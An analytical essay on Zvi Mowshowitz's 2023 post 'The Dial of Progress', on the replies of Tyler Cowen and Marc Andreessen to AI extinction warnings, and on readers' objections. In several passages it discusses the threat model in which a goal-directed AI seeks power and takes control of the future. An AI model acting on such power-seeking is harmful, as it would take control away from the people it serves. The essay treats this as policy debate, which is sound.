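# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Dial of Progress" and the one-dimensional framing of AI debates

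## What Cowen and Andreessen argued about AI in 2023

"The Dial of Progress" is an essay that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published in June 2023 on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on the forum LessWrong. The economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen, both of whom he respects, had just responded to warnings that AI might kill everyone, and Mowshowitz found their responses so weak that he looked for an explanation. He guessed that both men think public debate can only push all technology forward or hold all of it back, as if society had a single dial, and that even a narrow warning about AI therefore holds back technology as a whole. To judge whether this "one-dial theory" describes them fairly, we first need to look at what they wrote.

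Cowen is a George Mason University professor who directs the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, and co-founded the blog Marginal Revolution, according to The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. Andreessen helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* credits his standing as a public intellectual to three essays, including "It's Time to Build" and the June 2023 essay on AI.

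That second title could be a slogan for the progress movement, which Cowen helped to start. Its members study where scientific, technological and economic growth comes from and want more of it. Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, trace the movement to a mix of Californian technologists and economists, a background it shares with effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of the people worried about AI come from their movement. Members of the progress movement typically complain that permits and vetoes stop rich countries from building houses and power plants or trying new medicines. Mowshowitz agrees with nearly all of this, so he was arguing with people he would normally count as allies.

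### Cowen's March post

Cowen set out his view in a March 2023 Marginal Revolution post about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) and what he called the inevitable turn in human history. The Free Press reprinted the post in May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). Cowen begins by describing recent decades as unusual, since most living Americans have known only American dominance abroad and no truly radical technological change. He argues that AI is about to bring such change and that war may end American dominance. He compares AI to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Anyone replaying history, he argues, would still accept the press without hesitation. He expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably, but grants that the harms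 will be large in absolute terms.

Cowen then infers that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, since nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw where those would lead. Critics attacked this step. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also suspects that the pessimists are biased, because destruction is easier to describe than creation, and so people grow gloomier the longer they reason about an open future. For these reasons he declines to debate them on their own terms. He does support work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

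Mowshowitz answered the post passage by passage, and his main objection was that uncertainty does not favour safety. The probability of a "specific scenario" depends on how narrowly it is defined. If we divide the future into a thousand equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of 0.1%, so each is distant in Cowen's sense. But if humanity dies out in 300 of them, the probability of extinction is 30%. Mowshowitz thinks the share of futures that go badly is large, for a reason that requires no detailed forecast. If people create something that is smarter and faster than themselves, can copy itself and has been given a goal, then by default it ends up in control of the future, and few goals leave much room for humans. Another blogger, Scott Alexander, named Cowen's inference the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

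This limited objection seems right. If nobody can predict the outcome, it does not follow that extinction is a distant possibility. Mowshowitz's pessimism does not follow either. It rests on his claim about what smarter agents do by default, and a reader could reject that claim while agreeing that Cowen's inference fails.

Cowen makes a better argument later. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He thinks the old stability is ending anyway, so the choice is between upheaval with the benefits of AI, which might include help against other existential risks, and upheaval without them. If America waits, China may develop advanced AI first, and Cowen sees no hope of an international agreement when governments cannot even revive the World Trade Organization. His argument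 can hold even if the risk from AI is large, as long as the alternatives are worse.

Mowshowitz grants some of Cowen's argument. He had no hope of preventing GPT-5, and he considered the direct risks of systems like GPT-4 acceptable. But he replied that if everyone must board some plane eventually, that is a reason to work on air safety first. He also separated the race with China from the size of the danger. Purely as an illustration, he supposed that an American AI would kill everyone with probability 50% and a Chinese one with probability 75%. Going first might then be the right choice, though a terrible one, but it would still be wrong to treat the 50% as undefined and therefore close to zero. The remaining disagreement is about whether a delay would make AI any safer, and Cowen wrote little about that in his post beyond his doubts about diplomacy.

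### The extinction statement and Cowen's column

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (the CAIS statement), which set off the next round of debate. It reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and goes on to place that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such worries and to show how many experts shared them.

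Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had asked AI labs to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. The new statement did not call for any specific measure, which presumably made it easier to sign.

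In *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from the same week, Cowen predicts that the warning will produce more backlash than assent. He says in passing, without argument, that he does not think the current trajectory of AI poses an extinction risk. The column is about politics. He first argues that the more people use the word "extinction", the more likely the issue is to pass from ordinary regulators to the national security establishment, whose priority is to defeat foreign adversaries. Officials who hear that AI may be immensely powerful will want America's to be the most powerful. Cowen also favours American dominance, and he notes that this goal is a reason to speed up AI research.

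Cowen then considers how a congressional chief of staff would see the list of names. The signatories cluster on the West Coast, with some in Toronto and Britain and hardly any in the Midwest or the South. He asks where the community bankers and owners of auto dealerships are. Car dealers have no special knowledge of AI, but Cowen is concerned with political support, and a politician would read a list covering so few states and House districts as weak. Many signatories also build AI for a living, so people will ask why they don't just stop. He concedes that they have a legitimate reply (someone less responsible might take their place) but thinks it too complicated to win an argument in public. He also complains that they proposed nothing, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would bring plans for deflecting it.

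Some of this is shrewd political advice. The point about national security is the best in the column because it identifies a way a true warning could backfire, and events could support or refute it. But the column mostly fails as a response to the statement. Whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on whether the people warning about it have a plan. The organisers also said their aim was to show what experts believe, and for that purpose Hinton's signature counts for more than any number of car dealers'. The column gives Cowen's opinion on whether AI might kill everyone, but not his reasons for it.

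### Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"

Andreessen (2023), *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June, is a much longer and angrier text. It starts from the claim that intelligence improves almost every outcome people care about, from health and income to the handling of conflict. Andreessen argues that AI will add to human intelligence, so it should improve all of these further. He promises every child an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist a tireless collaborator. He also promises faster growth and higher wages, and expects fewer deaths in war because commanders will make better decisions. He considers developing and spreading AI a moral obligation.

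Andreessen attributes the widespread fear of AI to moral panic, which he says important new technologies have always set off, though he allows that a panic may contain a legitimate concern. He uses an idea from economics, "Baptists and Bootleggers", to explain who gains from this one. Under Prohibition, Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was ruining society, and bootleggers wanted one because it made their illegal trade profitable. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation shut out start-ups and open-source rivals (projects that publish their software for anyone to use). He argues that bootleggers tend to win, and gives banking as an example. After the financial crisis of 2008, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", Congress passed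 the Dodd-Frank Act, and the same banks are now much larger.

This argument is the strongest part of Andreessen's essay because it would hold even if the Baptists were right about the danger. A law prompted by a sound warning can still protect incumbents without reducing the danger. His evidence is weaker, since Dodd-Frank is a single case and some of the big banks had already grown by absorbing failing rivals during the crisis, before Congress acted. The theory also fits some signatories better than others. It fits the heads of AI companies, but Hinton, a retired professor who had just left Google, would gain little from a cartel of AI vendors. Andreessen stretches the category to cover such people by counting anyone who receives a salary or grant to study AI risk as a probable bootlegger. By that standard, his own interest is relevant too, since he ends the essay by promising his firm's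 backing to the engineers who build AI.

Andreessen admits that questioning motives is not enough, and turns to five supposed risks. He calls the idea that AI could cause human extinction a "category error". He argues that living things fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, asking what would test it and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The rest of that section returns to motives. He writes that some of the worried are boasting about the importance of their own work, that others are motivated by pay, and that "AI risk" as a whole has become an apocalyptic cult.

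The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote one of the better-known replies. He pointed out that the engineers who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown. People built that reactor, owned it and were supposed to control it, and it melted down without being alive. The worry about AI has the same form, except that, as Patel put it, AI may be more powerful than any human. A chess program plays to win, so a system can have a goal without being alive, at least in the sense that matters here.

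Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed a different problem. The essay first describes AI as infinitely compassionate and infinitely helpful, but when it turns to danger, it describes AI as mere code that wants nothing. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he had no stake in defending the pessimists, but he still thought Andreessen had answered the question with name-calling. Andreessen's later prediction that AI will probably become the control layer for everything in the world also fits poorly with describing it as mere code.

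A defender of Andreessen could fairly answer that meltdowns and epidemics are known physical processes, whereas an AI beyond human control was a conjecture in 2023, and that governments should not regulate conjectures. Andreessen's question about tests fits this defense and is worth asking anyone who forecasts disaster. It supports asking for evidence and looking for warning signs, but not his confidence that there is nothing to find.

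Andreessen addresses three more of the risks briefly. He argues that restrictions on harmful output will grow into censorship, that automation has always ended in more jobs at higher wages, and that the makers of a technology get rich by selling it to everyone, which spreads the gains. He accepts the fifth risk, that bad people will use AI to do bad things. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, because he thinks the knowledge of how to build AI is already everywhere and only a totalitarian state could suppress it.

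The policy proposals follow from all this:

- Large AI companies should build as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors.
- Start-ups should compete on the same terms, with neither help nor hindrance from the state.
- Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers at all.
- Governments should work with private firms to use AI against crime, disease and other threats.
- The West should aim for global dominance in AI, because the greatest risk is that China achieves it first.

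### How close they come to the one-dial theory

Neither Cowen nor Andreessen gives the one-dial theory as a reason in any of these texts. In his column, Cowen does judge a warning by its effects, but he says that talk of extinction brings in national security officials and speeds AI up. On the one-dial theory, the same talk should slow AI down, along with everything else. Perhaps the nearest he came that spring was on a podcast with the economist Russ Roberts. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he objected that the worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. That is a general suspicion of restrictions, which is much weaker than claiming that no narrow restriction is possible.

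Andreessen comes closer to Mowshowitz's idea of a single dial. He had watched governments and activists press social media companies to remove content, and he concluded that the slippery slope is "an inevitability" and that once a framework exists for restricting even the worst material, demands for further restriction never stop. This treats speech restrictions as a single dial. Mowshowitz's dial also covers housing and energy, and Andreessen does not say that restrictions on AI would spread to them. He mentions housing, education and health care as sectors where government keeps new technology out, but only to explain inequality.

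Andreessen's purpose in writing was openly political, though. Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023) reported his explanation that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) then recommended the essay to Cowen's readers. It reproduced the passage on misuse, where Andreessen concedes a risk, but not the "category error" argument. The post is too short to show whether Cowen thought that argument was sound or thought the essay was useful either way. Mowshowitz's theory is a guess that he thought the latter.

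## Mowshowitz's theory of the single dial and the bargain he offered

Mowshowitz's guess about Cowen and Andreessen is one of three claims in his post, and he takes a different view of each:

- Public debate has roughly one dial. Mowshowitz thinks this is partly true.
- Cowen and Andreessen believe this and choose their public arguments accordingly. He offers this only as a theory.
- Anyone who believes it should praise progress by whatever means work, whether or not the arguments are sound. He rejects this.

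Mowshowitz writes that in practice there is one dial, but in the next sentence he says he does not think it is that simple. A reader of his blog pointed out that Cowen writes about immigration with plenty of nuance. Mowshowitz replied that the theory does not rule out all nuance. He thinks Cowen is careful about immigration because demanding too much of it would cause a backlash against both immigration and progress generally. This makes the theory easier to believe but also weaker. If Cowen can ask the public for more immigration within limits, it's not obvious why nobody can ask for more technology within limits.

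The theory could be true even if neither Cowen nor Andreessen planned anything. Russ Roberts, who had interviewed Cowen about AI risk that spring, later interviewed Mowshowitz on EconTalk. *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), according to its summary, uses the theory to explain why discussion of extinction is generally so shallow. People assume that everyone must be either for or against technological progress. Someone can absorb that assumption without noticing, whereas Mowshowitz's post mostly describes people choosing their rhetoric deliberately.

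### Why a narrow exception is supposed to fail

Mowshowitz takes his image from Isaac Asimov, who wrote that there is a single light of science and that brightening it anywhere brightens it everywhere. The dial stands for how far people can act without asking permission, and countless small decisions move it. When it goes up (Yay Progress), people build more houses and power plants, do more ambitious research and start more businesses. There are also more accidents, some people lose their jobs, and something may go badly wrong. When it goes down (Boo Progress), people need permission for more of what they do, and growth levels off. There are fewer accidents, and some existing jobs survive. Inequality could fall, or it could rise as an elite takes control. Established interests do well, and people never learn what benefits they missed.

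Mowshowitz describes Cowen and Andreessen as believing that a society that keeps the dial low will perish. In their view, the best policy would still be to push for progress almost everywhere and make a careful exception for whatever might kill everyone, but public debate is too crude to deliver that exception. They expect that a campaign for it would slow down other fields, and that within AI it would produce rules that favour insiders and restrict everyday uses without addressing the real danger.

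Mowshowitz doesn't explain why the rules would turn out this way, but it is easy to think of reasons. Legislators can't tell what rules to write from a message as blunt as "AI is dangerous", so the companies with the most lawyers will offer to help, as Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers predicts. Legislators also find it easier to regulate what voters have already seen, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, than a training method that might produce an uncontrollable system in five years.

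Slowing down other fields makes a society poorer and more anxious, which leads it to make worse decisions, including about AI. So even someone who cares only about preventing extinction has a reason to avoid slowing those fields.

The theory still allows for private work, because it is about what a mass audience can absorb, and a few officials or engineers in a room can absorb much more. Mowshowitz compares this to "secret congress", the idea that American legislators cooperate best on matters that get no publicity. This part of the theory explains how Cowen could fund alignment research and dismiss the public warnings without being inconsistent.

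### The Covid precedent

The best evidence that Cowen thinks this way comes from the pandemic. In *Variolation (+ Isolation) May Cut Covid19 Deaths 3-30X* (2020), Robin Hanson, Cowen's fellow economist at George Mason University, proposed deliberately infecting volunteers with very small doses of the virus. Variolation was the eighteenth-century practice of giving people a low dose of smallpox, which cut the death rate by a factor of 10 to 30. Hanson argued that a small first dose gives the body more time to respond to the virus, and that the same method might cut Covid deaths by a factor of 3 to 30. Young, healthy volunteers would stay in "Hero Hotels" until tests showed they had recovered. In one simulation, each volunteer accepted an extra 0.20% chance of death to spare someone else a 6.5% chance, even without any benefit from the low dose. Hanson wanted a trial with a few thousand people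 at most, and asked governments only for the kind of legal permission they give vaccine trials.

On 31 March 2020 Hanson complained that Cowen had associated him with an article about the Netherlands, where a weak lockdown was letting many people catch the virus at a controlled pace. Hanson had argued only for combining infection with isolation. Cowen edited the post, but said that Hanson's plan would in practice amount to the Dutch approach, because every proposal passes through "public choice" (the bargaining of voters, politicians and officials) and Hanson would not be in charge. Hanson asked whether merely allowing small groups to infect themselves would lead governments to let the pandemic run wild. Cowen said it would, because governments and experts could send only "a very blunt set of messages", which also had to be fairly universal.

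This is very close to the one-dial theory, and Cowen stated it openly three years before the argument about AI. Mowshowitz gives a small example of the problem when he describes the plan as deliberately infecting the young to minimise total harm, which leaves out the volunteers' consent and their isolation. But the exchange supports only part of the theory. Cowen said that one message about Covid would blur into another, not that it would change how people felt about nuclear power. He also criticised a proposal by predicting how the public would receive it, which is different from making bad arguments against it.

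Mowshowitz thinks the pandemic mostly did have one dial. One camp always wanted to do more against the virus, the other wanted to return to normal, and they fought over where to set the dial instead of weighing the pros and cons of each measure. Many people later concluded that a sensible strict policy would have been worthwhile, but that they should have chosen freedom over the strict policy they actually got.

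He also lists cases where nuanced positions succeeded. Over time, policy became relatively sane about masks and cleaning surfaces. People learned to distinguish indoor from outdoor gatherings and to treat singing as especially risky. He credits those who kept saying they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the stupid one. Without them, he argues, nobody in power would have had an incentive to choose the sensible version.

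I think this is the most important step in the post because it makes the number of dials depend partly on what people do. If everyone who understands the details decides that arguing about them is hopeless, the debate will have only one dial, so anyone who uses the theory to excuse crude arguments is helping to make it true.

Mowshowitz ends the Covid section with a harder case. He imagines that you had strong evidence of a 50% chance that the virus would mutate into a threat to humanity unless the world suppressed it, but few people believed you. Slightly stricter rules would hardly help. Only real suppression together with a very bold research project would work, and joining the camp that wanted more restrictions would probably make matters worse. Mowshowitz asks what you should have done, but does not answer. He thinks people who warn about AI are in much the same position.

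### When a warning is worth its cost

It is easier to see what the two sides disagree about with some numbers. The formula below is a reconstruction with invented figures, and Mowshowitz does not use one. Suppose someone is deciding whether to warn the public about AI, and expects the warning to lead to rules that slow AI down. Let q be the chance that the rules are well aimed, and B the gain if they are. Let H be the harm if every other field slowed down equally, and s the spillover, meaning the fraction of that slowdown that actually reaches other fields. The warning pays if

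qB > sH

If B = 100, H = 40 and q = 0.1, the expected gain is 10. If half of the slowdown spreads (s = 0.5), the expected harm is 20, which exceeds the gain, so the warning is not worth giving. If only a fifth spreads (s = 0.2), the expected harm falls to 8 and the warning is worthwhile. The expected gain and harm are equal at s = 0.25.

A strict believer in the single dial would set s at 1 and q near 0, so hardly any warning would be worth giving. But the answer also depends on B. If we raise B to 1,000 because everyone's life is at stake, the warning is worth giving even when the whole slowdown spreads (100 > 40), and it would remain so unless q were below 0.04. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, as Cowen does, would use a smaller B and could reject the warning even if spillover were only moderate. So two people could agree about how public debate works and still disagree about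 whether to give the warning.

The formula leaves out the harm that badly aimed rules do within AI. If that harm is 5, the expected harm is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the warning with s = 0.2 now fails (10 < 12.5). So it matters a lot whether regulation would merely protect incumbents.

If a warning fails this test, that is a reason to stay quiet or speak in private, but not to call the danger imaginary. A believer in the dial could fairly reply that other people are already warning the public, so somebody has to push back. But they can do that with sound arguments, for example about the costs of regulation or about China.

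### Why Mowshowitz would turn the dial up anyway

Mowshowitz says that if he controlled a general dial, he would turn it as high as it could realistically go, though he accepts that this would also speed up AI and might get everyone killed, or killed sooner. He thinks the gains are worth that risk because people in a growing, confident society have time to think, are less hostile to each other, and are freer to object when something looks wrong. He also thinks people will make sacrifices for the future only if they have a future they want to protect, and that too many now don't.

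He then imagines two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else. If people could turn the second up to 11, there would be less pressure to keep AI at 10, and he expects Cowen and Andreessen would be more willing to suggest caution. He thinks supporters of progress are losing in most fields and have come to treat AI as their last hope, whatever the risks.

This plausibly explains why they argue about AI so fiercely, but it fits badly with a literal single dial. AI could be the last hope only if it was still fairly free when housing and energy were not, so different fields must already have had different settings. The theory then reduces to the claim that people running a public campaign cannot choose which setting they move.

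Mowshowitz names Hanson as someone who openly takes the maximal position, with AI included. The original post described Hanson as expecting human extinction, and Hanson objected in the comments on Mowshowitz's blog. He said that he expected our descendants to change a great deal over the long run, but that "extinction" had the wrong connotation. He asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are extinct because we are so different from them. (Another reader answered that they were *Homo erectus*, and that most people do call them extinct.)

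Mowshowitz replied that, as he understood it from their discussions, Hanson expected computer programs to replace humans much sooner than in a million years, and that most of these programs would not share our values and would change according to what was fittest. He apologised for not checking first and changed the text. The new version says that Hanson expects biological humans to be replaced by machines that are very different from us and mostly do not share our values, and that Mowshowitz himself would consider this extinction. It adds that Hanson considers the machines our descendants and thinks the alternative is worse. Hanson still found "mostly" too strong, since he expected only some differences in values. He agreed that change would probably be faster than in the past, but did not see what speed had to do with extinction.

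The two men expect fairly similar events and disagree about how much of what we value would survive them. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list of his media appearances, includes an August 2023 article by Tom Edwards whose headline, "AIs will be our kids, not our killers", sums up Hanson's side. His case for building AI quickly doesn't depend on the one-dial theory. He says what he expects and defends it as good, so his opponents can argue with him directly.

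### The bargain

Mowshowitz wants the same directness from everyone else. He can see why someone who thinks civilisation is at stake and accuracy makes no difference would start using arguments as soldiers, attacking opponents' motives, demanding rigour only from the other side, and repeating refuted claims. He asks both sides to stop, whatever their opponents do, partly because he thinks only carefully designed solutions can prevent extinction, and nobody can design them in a debate where the details don't matter.

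Mowshowitz thinks people who dismiss the danger of AI with bad arguments are being disloyal to their natural allies. He admits that they could find this self-righteous and think he is the disloyal one, because he keeps pushing the dial the wrong way when he should know better. Since both sides want more progress and neither wants to die, he suggests that they trade, though he calls his proposals speculations.

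He first proposes that both sides discuss the theory openly, saying what they really believe about how public debate works, what effects different measures would have, and what evidence would change their minds. He argues that this is safe because most people will ignore such a subtle discussion if the theory is true, and working out the truth matters most if it is false. The argument is neat but a little too quick. An admission such as "I made that argument for effect" is not subtle, and an opponent could quote it for years, so the people with the most to confess would take the biggest risk.

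In a second trade, people worried about AI would put less effort into the mainstream media, while still trying to persuade and recruit experts. In return, supporters of progress would help them privately with AI labs and important officials. Mowshowitz had some reason to think this could work, since he mentions in the comments that Cowen is more direct, and far more helpful, in person. The worried side would give up more, because it would exchange public pressure for help that outsiders could not see or verify.

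The trade on spending draws on Jason Crawford, a writer in the progress movement. In *Will AI kill us all?* Crawford describes one camp as pessimistic to the point of fatalism and the other as optimistic to the point of complacency. He addresses people who love technology and are tempted to join the optimists out of worry or anger. *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, the version in his Roots of Progress newsletter, recommends acknowledging the risks and making a plan to solve them. Crawford is also a counterexample to the strict theory, because he supports progress in general but publicly made an exception for the dangers of AI.

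Under this trade, people worried about AI would stop asking for a slowdown and instead ask for equal investment in safety while development continues. Geoffrey Hinton had suggested a simple version, matching every dollar spent on making AI more capable with a dollar spent on making sure it doesn't kill us. Mowshowitz knew this ratio was far higher than even Anthropic's, but he didn't think it absurd. He argued that humans already spend most of their resources on civilising one another, and that AI will leave less room for error. He didn't spell out what supporters of progress would give in return, but presumably they would have to back the spending. That would be a large concession for an AI company, and it would help only if money could buy a solution in time.

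Shared advocacy in other fields looks like the easiest trade. People who worry about AI would argue publicly for more housing and energy, easier immigration, faster medical research and the everyday benefits of AI, using only arguments they believe. Mowshowitz was already doing this. Supporters of progress would shift their attention to the same subjects and stop making bad arguments about extinction. Cowen had said in a lecture that he was tired of the topic and hesitated to bring it up, and Mowshowitz replies that Cowen could decline to discuss it in public and say why. Neither side would have to change its mind about AI. The trade would also reduce the spillover in the formula, because a warning is harder to mistake for an attack on technology when the person giving it also campaigns for more power plants.

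Mowshowitz also tentatively suggests that the two sides could work together on the details of regulation. The worried would spend less time calling for action in general and more time designing rules that work. Their critics would stop insisting that good rules are impossible, since he thinks this insistence helps make them so. All of these trades are difficult in practice because nobody can make commitments for either side. Cowen could change what he writes, but Mowshowitz could not promise that thousands of other people would stop calling for a pause.

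## Objections, rival explanations and the LessWrong Review

Mowshowitz asked for an open discussion of his theory. The LessWrong version of the post drew 120 comments, though many drifted into nuclear war, bunkers and life extension, and readers also commented on his blog. Some commenters denied that public debate has a single dial. Others accepted the dial but didn't see why it should make anyone cheer for AI, or thought Cowen and Andreessen had simpler motives than Mowshowitz attributed to them.

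### Whether public debate has one dial

One LessWrong reader objected that societies had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering, not always wisely, while the rest of technology kept advancing. Another pointed out that the world agreed not to clone humans long before anyone had cloned one. If the theory were strictly true, campaigns like these would have slowed other technologies too.

Nuclear power is a more complicated example than it looks, though. In *The techno-optimist's fallacy* (2023), Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, recounts how activists in the 1970s won rules so burdensome that building reactors became unprofitable, even though oil crises and coal smoke should have made them attractive. Some of the leaders opposed cheap energy as such. Yglesias quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who both feared what people would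 do with it. He thinks their ideas still affect disputes about where to put renewable power and long-distance transmission lines.

So a campaign against one technology did spill over into others, at least within energy. It also chose the wrong target, because countries that gave up on reactors kept burning dirtier and more dangerous fuels. Cowen and Andreessen could fairly say they fear the same for AI. But computers and the internet developed in the same decades, so the spillover was far from complete.

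A reader of Mowshowitz's blog commented that most people already want governments to regulate superweapons and don't think of them as "progress". Someone replied that people feel differently about a technology that also has ordinary uses. This helps explain why a narrow exception is easy to make for nerve gas but harder for a program that might be dangerous one day and currently helps people with their homework.

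Another reader thought past restrictions on technology were a poor guide to whether AI could be restricted, because governments had given up little by imposing them. Restricting nuclear power meant forgoing slightly cheaper electricity, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of what people can do) might multiply a country's output many times over. This may be right, but it is a different explanation from Mowshowitz's, because if AI is hard to restrict due to its value, the public's trouble with nuance is not the main obstacle.

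### How people could create the dial by believing in it

The reader who brought up nuclear power also explained differently what went wrong during Covid. In this reader's account, elites on both sides assumed that the public could not follow a qualified message, so they simplified their messages until they were false. Officials first said that masks don't work, when they meant that masks were scarce and health workers needed them more. Then they said that masks work, when they meant that the evidence was incomplete but the odds were good. Contrarians went back to saying that masks don't work, when they could have said that masks probably do something but nobody had run a rigorous enough study.

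Each of the accurate messages fits in a sentence, so it is hard to believe that all of them were too complicated for the public. People might still have misunderstood them, since Cowen worried that a careful message gets mixed up with a cruder one. But we can't conclude from the pandemic that the public is incapable of nuance if the people addressing the public rarely tried any.

Mowshowitz's account of Covid already implied that the number of dials depends partly on how people argue. A LessWrong reader called the theory partly self-fulfilling for this reason, and compared the dial to other social constructs, which lose their power only when enough people stop believing in them.

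Suppose, for illustration, that audiences notice careful distinctions only once 30% of prominent commentators are making them. If 10% do, a newcomer who tries it is likely to be misunderstood and soon gives up and picks a side. If 50% do, the newcomer gets a fair hearing and continues. The same public could settle into either pattern. In the first, anyone who tested the one-dial theory by making careful distinctions on their own would find that it was true.

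The example also shows why the reader's advice, to refuse the single dial and make more dials, is hard to follow. Below the threshold, each person who follows it is misunderstood and changes very little. A group that agreed to start together would do better, and Mowshowitz's bargain was roughly meant to bring about such an agreement.

Other readers guessed at why the debate stays so crude. One had noticed that when an argument mentions several things people already dislike, they come to dislike all of it, including the parts they would otherwise accept. The same reader recalled that people took a while to divide into camps over masks and vaccines, and that Donald Trump's support for vaccination never fitted the final division. Another blamed Twitter for putting everyone into one conversation, and hoped that nuance would return as people moved to smaller ones.

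### Whether one dial is a reason to cheer for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was willing to accept the dial framing. He expected the singularity (roughly, the point at which AI becomes better than humans at improving AI and technology starts advancing very quickly) within that decade or the next, whether people cheered or booed. He thought it would probably go badly, and that booing would delay it a little and make a good outcome more likely, so he saw no sense in cheering for AGI.

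This objection is stronger than the historical ones because it applies even if Cowen and Andreessen's whole theory of public debate is right. It works only if AGI is near, AGI is dangerous by default and delay helps. Readers disputed all three claims.

One of them wanted to bet on the date and asked for at least 25 times the stake if 2030 arrived without a singularity. Kokotajlo replied that he would have to be 96% confident to accept, which he had never claimed to be, and that money would be nearly worthless to him in the world where he won. He offered instead to take $1,000 immediately and repay $1,020 plus stock-market growth in January 2030. They never agreed on terms.

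Much of the pessimism about AI relies on "instrumental convergence", the idea that an agent with almost any goal will seek power and resources to achieve it. A reader argued that companies had little reason to build systems with enough freedom to learn such behaviour, because those systems had turned out to be the least capable. On this view, the useful systems would be safe enough to help with alignment research. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a huge crux and said he would be much more optimistic if the argument convinced him. Another reader objected that people want AGI because it could plan and pursue goals in the world, so they would build agents on purpose, as companies have since done.

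On delay, one reader argued that every country has its own dials, and that if one country turns up AI far enough, the rest must follow or lose. The reader also complained that American renewable energy projects were waiting four years on average for permission while China went ahead. This argument, which Cowen also makes about China, answers Kokotajlo better than the one-dial theory does because it doesn't depend on what the public can understand.

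The reader who had raised nuclear power then argued that the theory is instead a reason to turn the dial down. If humans really can't treat one technology differently from another, the reader reasoned, they will sooner or later build something they can't survive, and nuclear weapons are already hard enough to live with.

Mowshowitz could reply that a rich and confident society makes better decisions, including about AI. But a society with only one dial could not use that better judgment to single out AI, at least in public, so he would have to rely on private work in AI labs and government. His reply is much stronger if the dial is only partly real, as he believes. Turning everything down would also deprive people of medicines, energy and homes, so even a reader who accepts the argument might want to be very sure of the premise first.

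The commenter dr_s objected on ethical grounds that plenty of people might understand the singularity well and still not want it. Telling them they can only have all of progress or none leaves out options they might prefer, and dr_s called this manipulation. The complaint applies only to people who privately think a narrow exception is possible, since someone who sincerely thinks it impossible may be mistaken but isn't hiding anything.

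One blog reader distrusted both camps' forecasts, arguing that daily life changed far more between 1910 and 1960 than in the next fifty years, and that the safest prediction is that tomorrow will resemble yesterday. On this view, AI optimists and pessimists are both dissatisfied with the ordinary world. *New Savanna*, a blog that quoted Yglesias's article that October, made a similar comparison in the title *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin* (2023). Three more years of rapid AI progress have made it less safe to predict that tomorrow will resemble yesterday.

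### Other explanations of Cowen and Andreessen

Mowshowitz was puzzled only because he thought both men were excellent thinkers. One LessWrong reader disagreed about Andreessen, citing crypto as evidence. Andreessen's firm had $7.6 billion in crypto, but the reader said that the year before, Andreessen had been unable to explain coherently a single use for Web3, a plan to rebuild internet services on blockchains. A theory about extinction warnings doesn't explain that, while the simpler idea that Andreessen argues badly for things he has invested in explains his arguments about both crypto and AI.

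Another reader answered that one example outside AI was not enough to establish a habit. A defender of Mowshowitz could add that crypto is on the dial too, and that someone who supports every technology will sometimes support one he can't explain.

Another LessWrong reader thought Andreessen was protecting his business. His public profile brings start-ups and investors to his firm, and the investors might doubt his commitment to maximum profit if he called for AI regulation. The same reader asked how Mowshowitz's theory fits with Andreessen's reported opposition to new housing near his home. People often oppose things in their own neighbourhood that they support for the country, so his opposition is weak evidence about whether he believes in the dial. It still fits poorly with the picture of a man who thinks civilisation will perish unless people are free to build.

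Yglesias thinks some optimists became so annoyed by Luddites, socialists and opponents of growth that they talked themselves into the opposite position, or at least into saying they held it. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog likewise expected ordinary motivated reasoning, in which people choose a conclusion before considering the arguments.

Another reader argued that rich societies have become afraid of risk, so progress in most fields requires many people to agree, while a few people with computers can still advance AI. This defense of AI doesn't depend on a single dial, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to protect AI in particular, even if the public is good at nuance.

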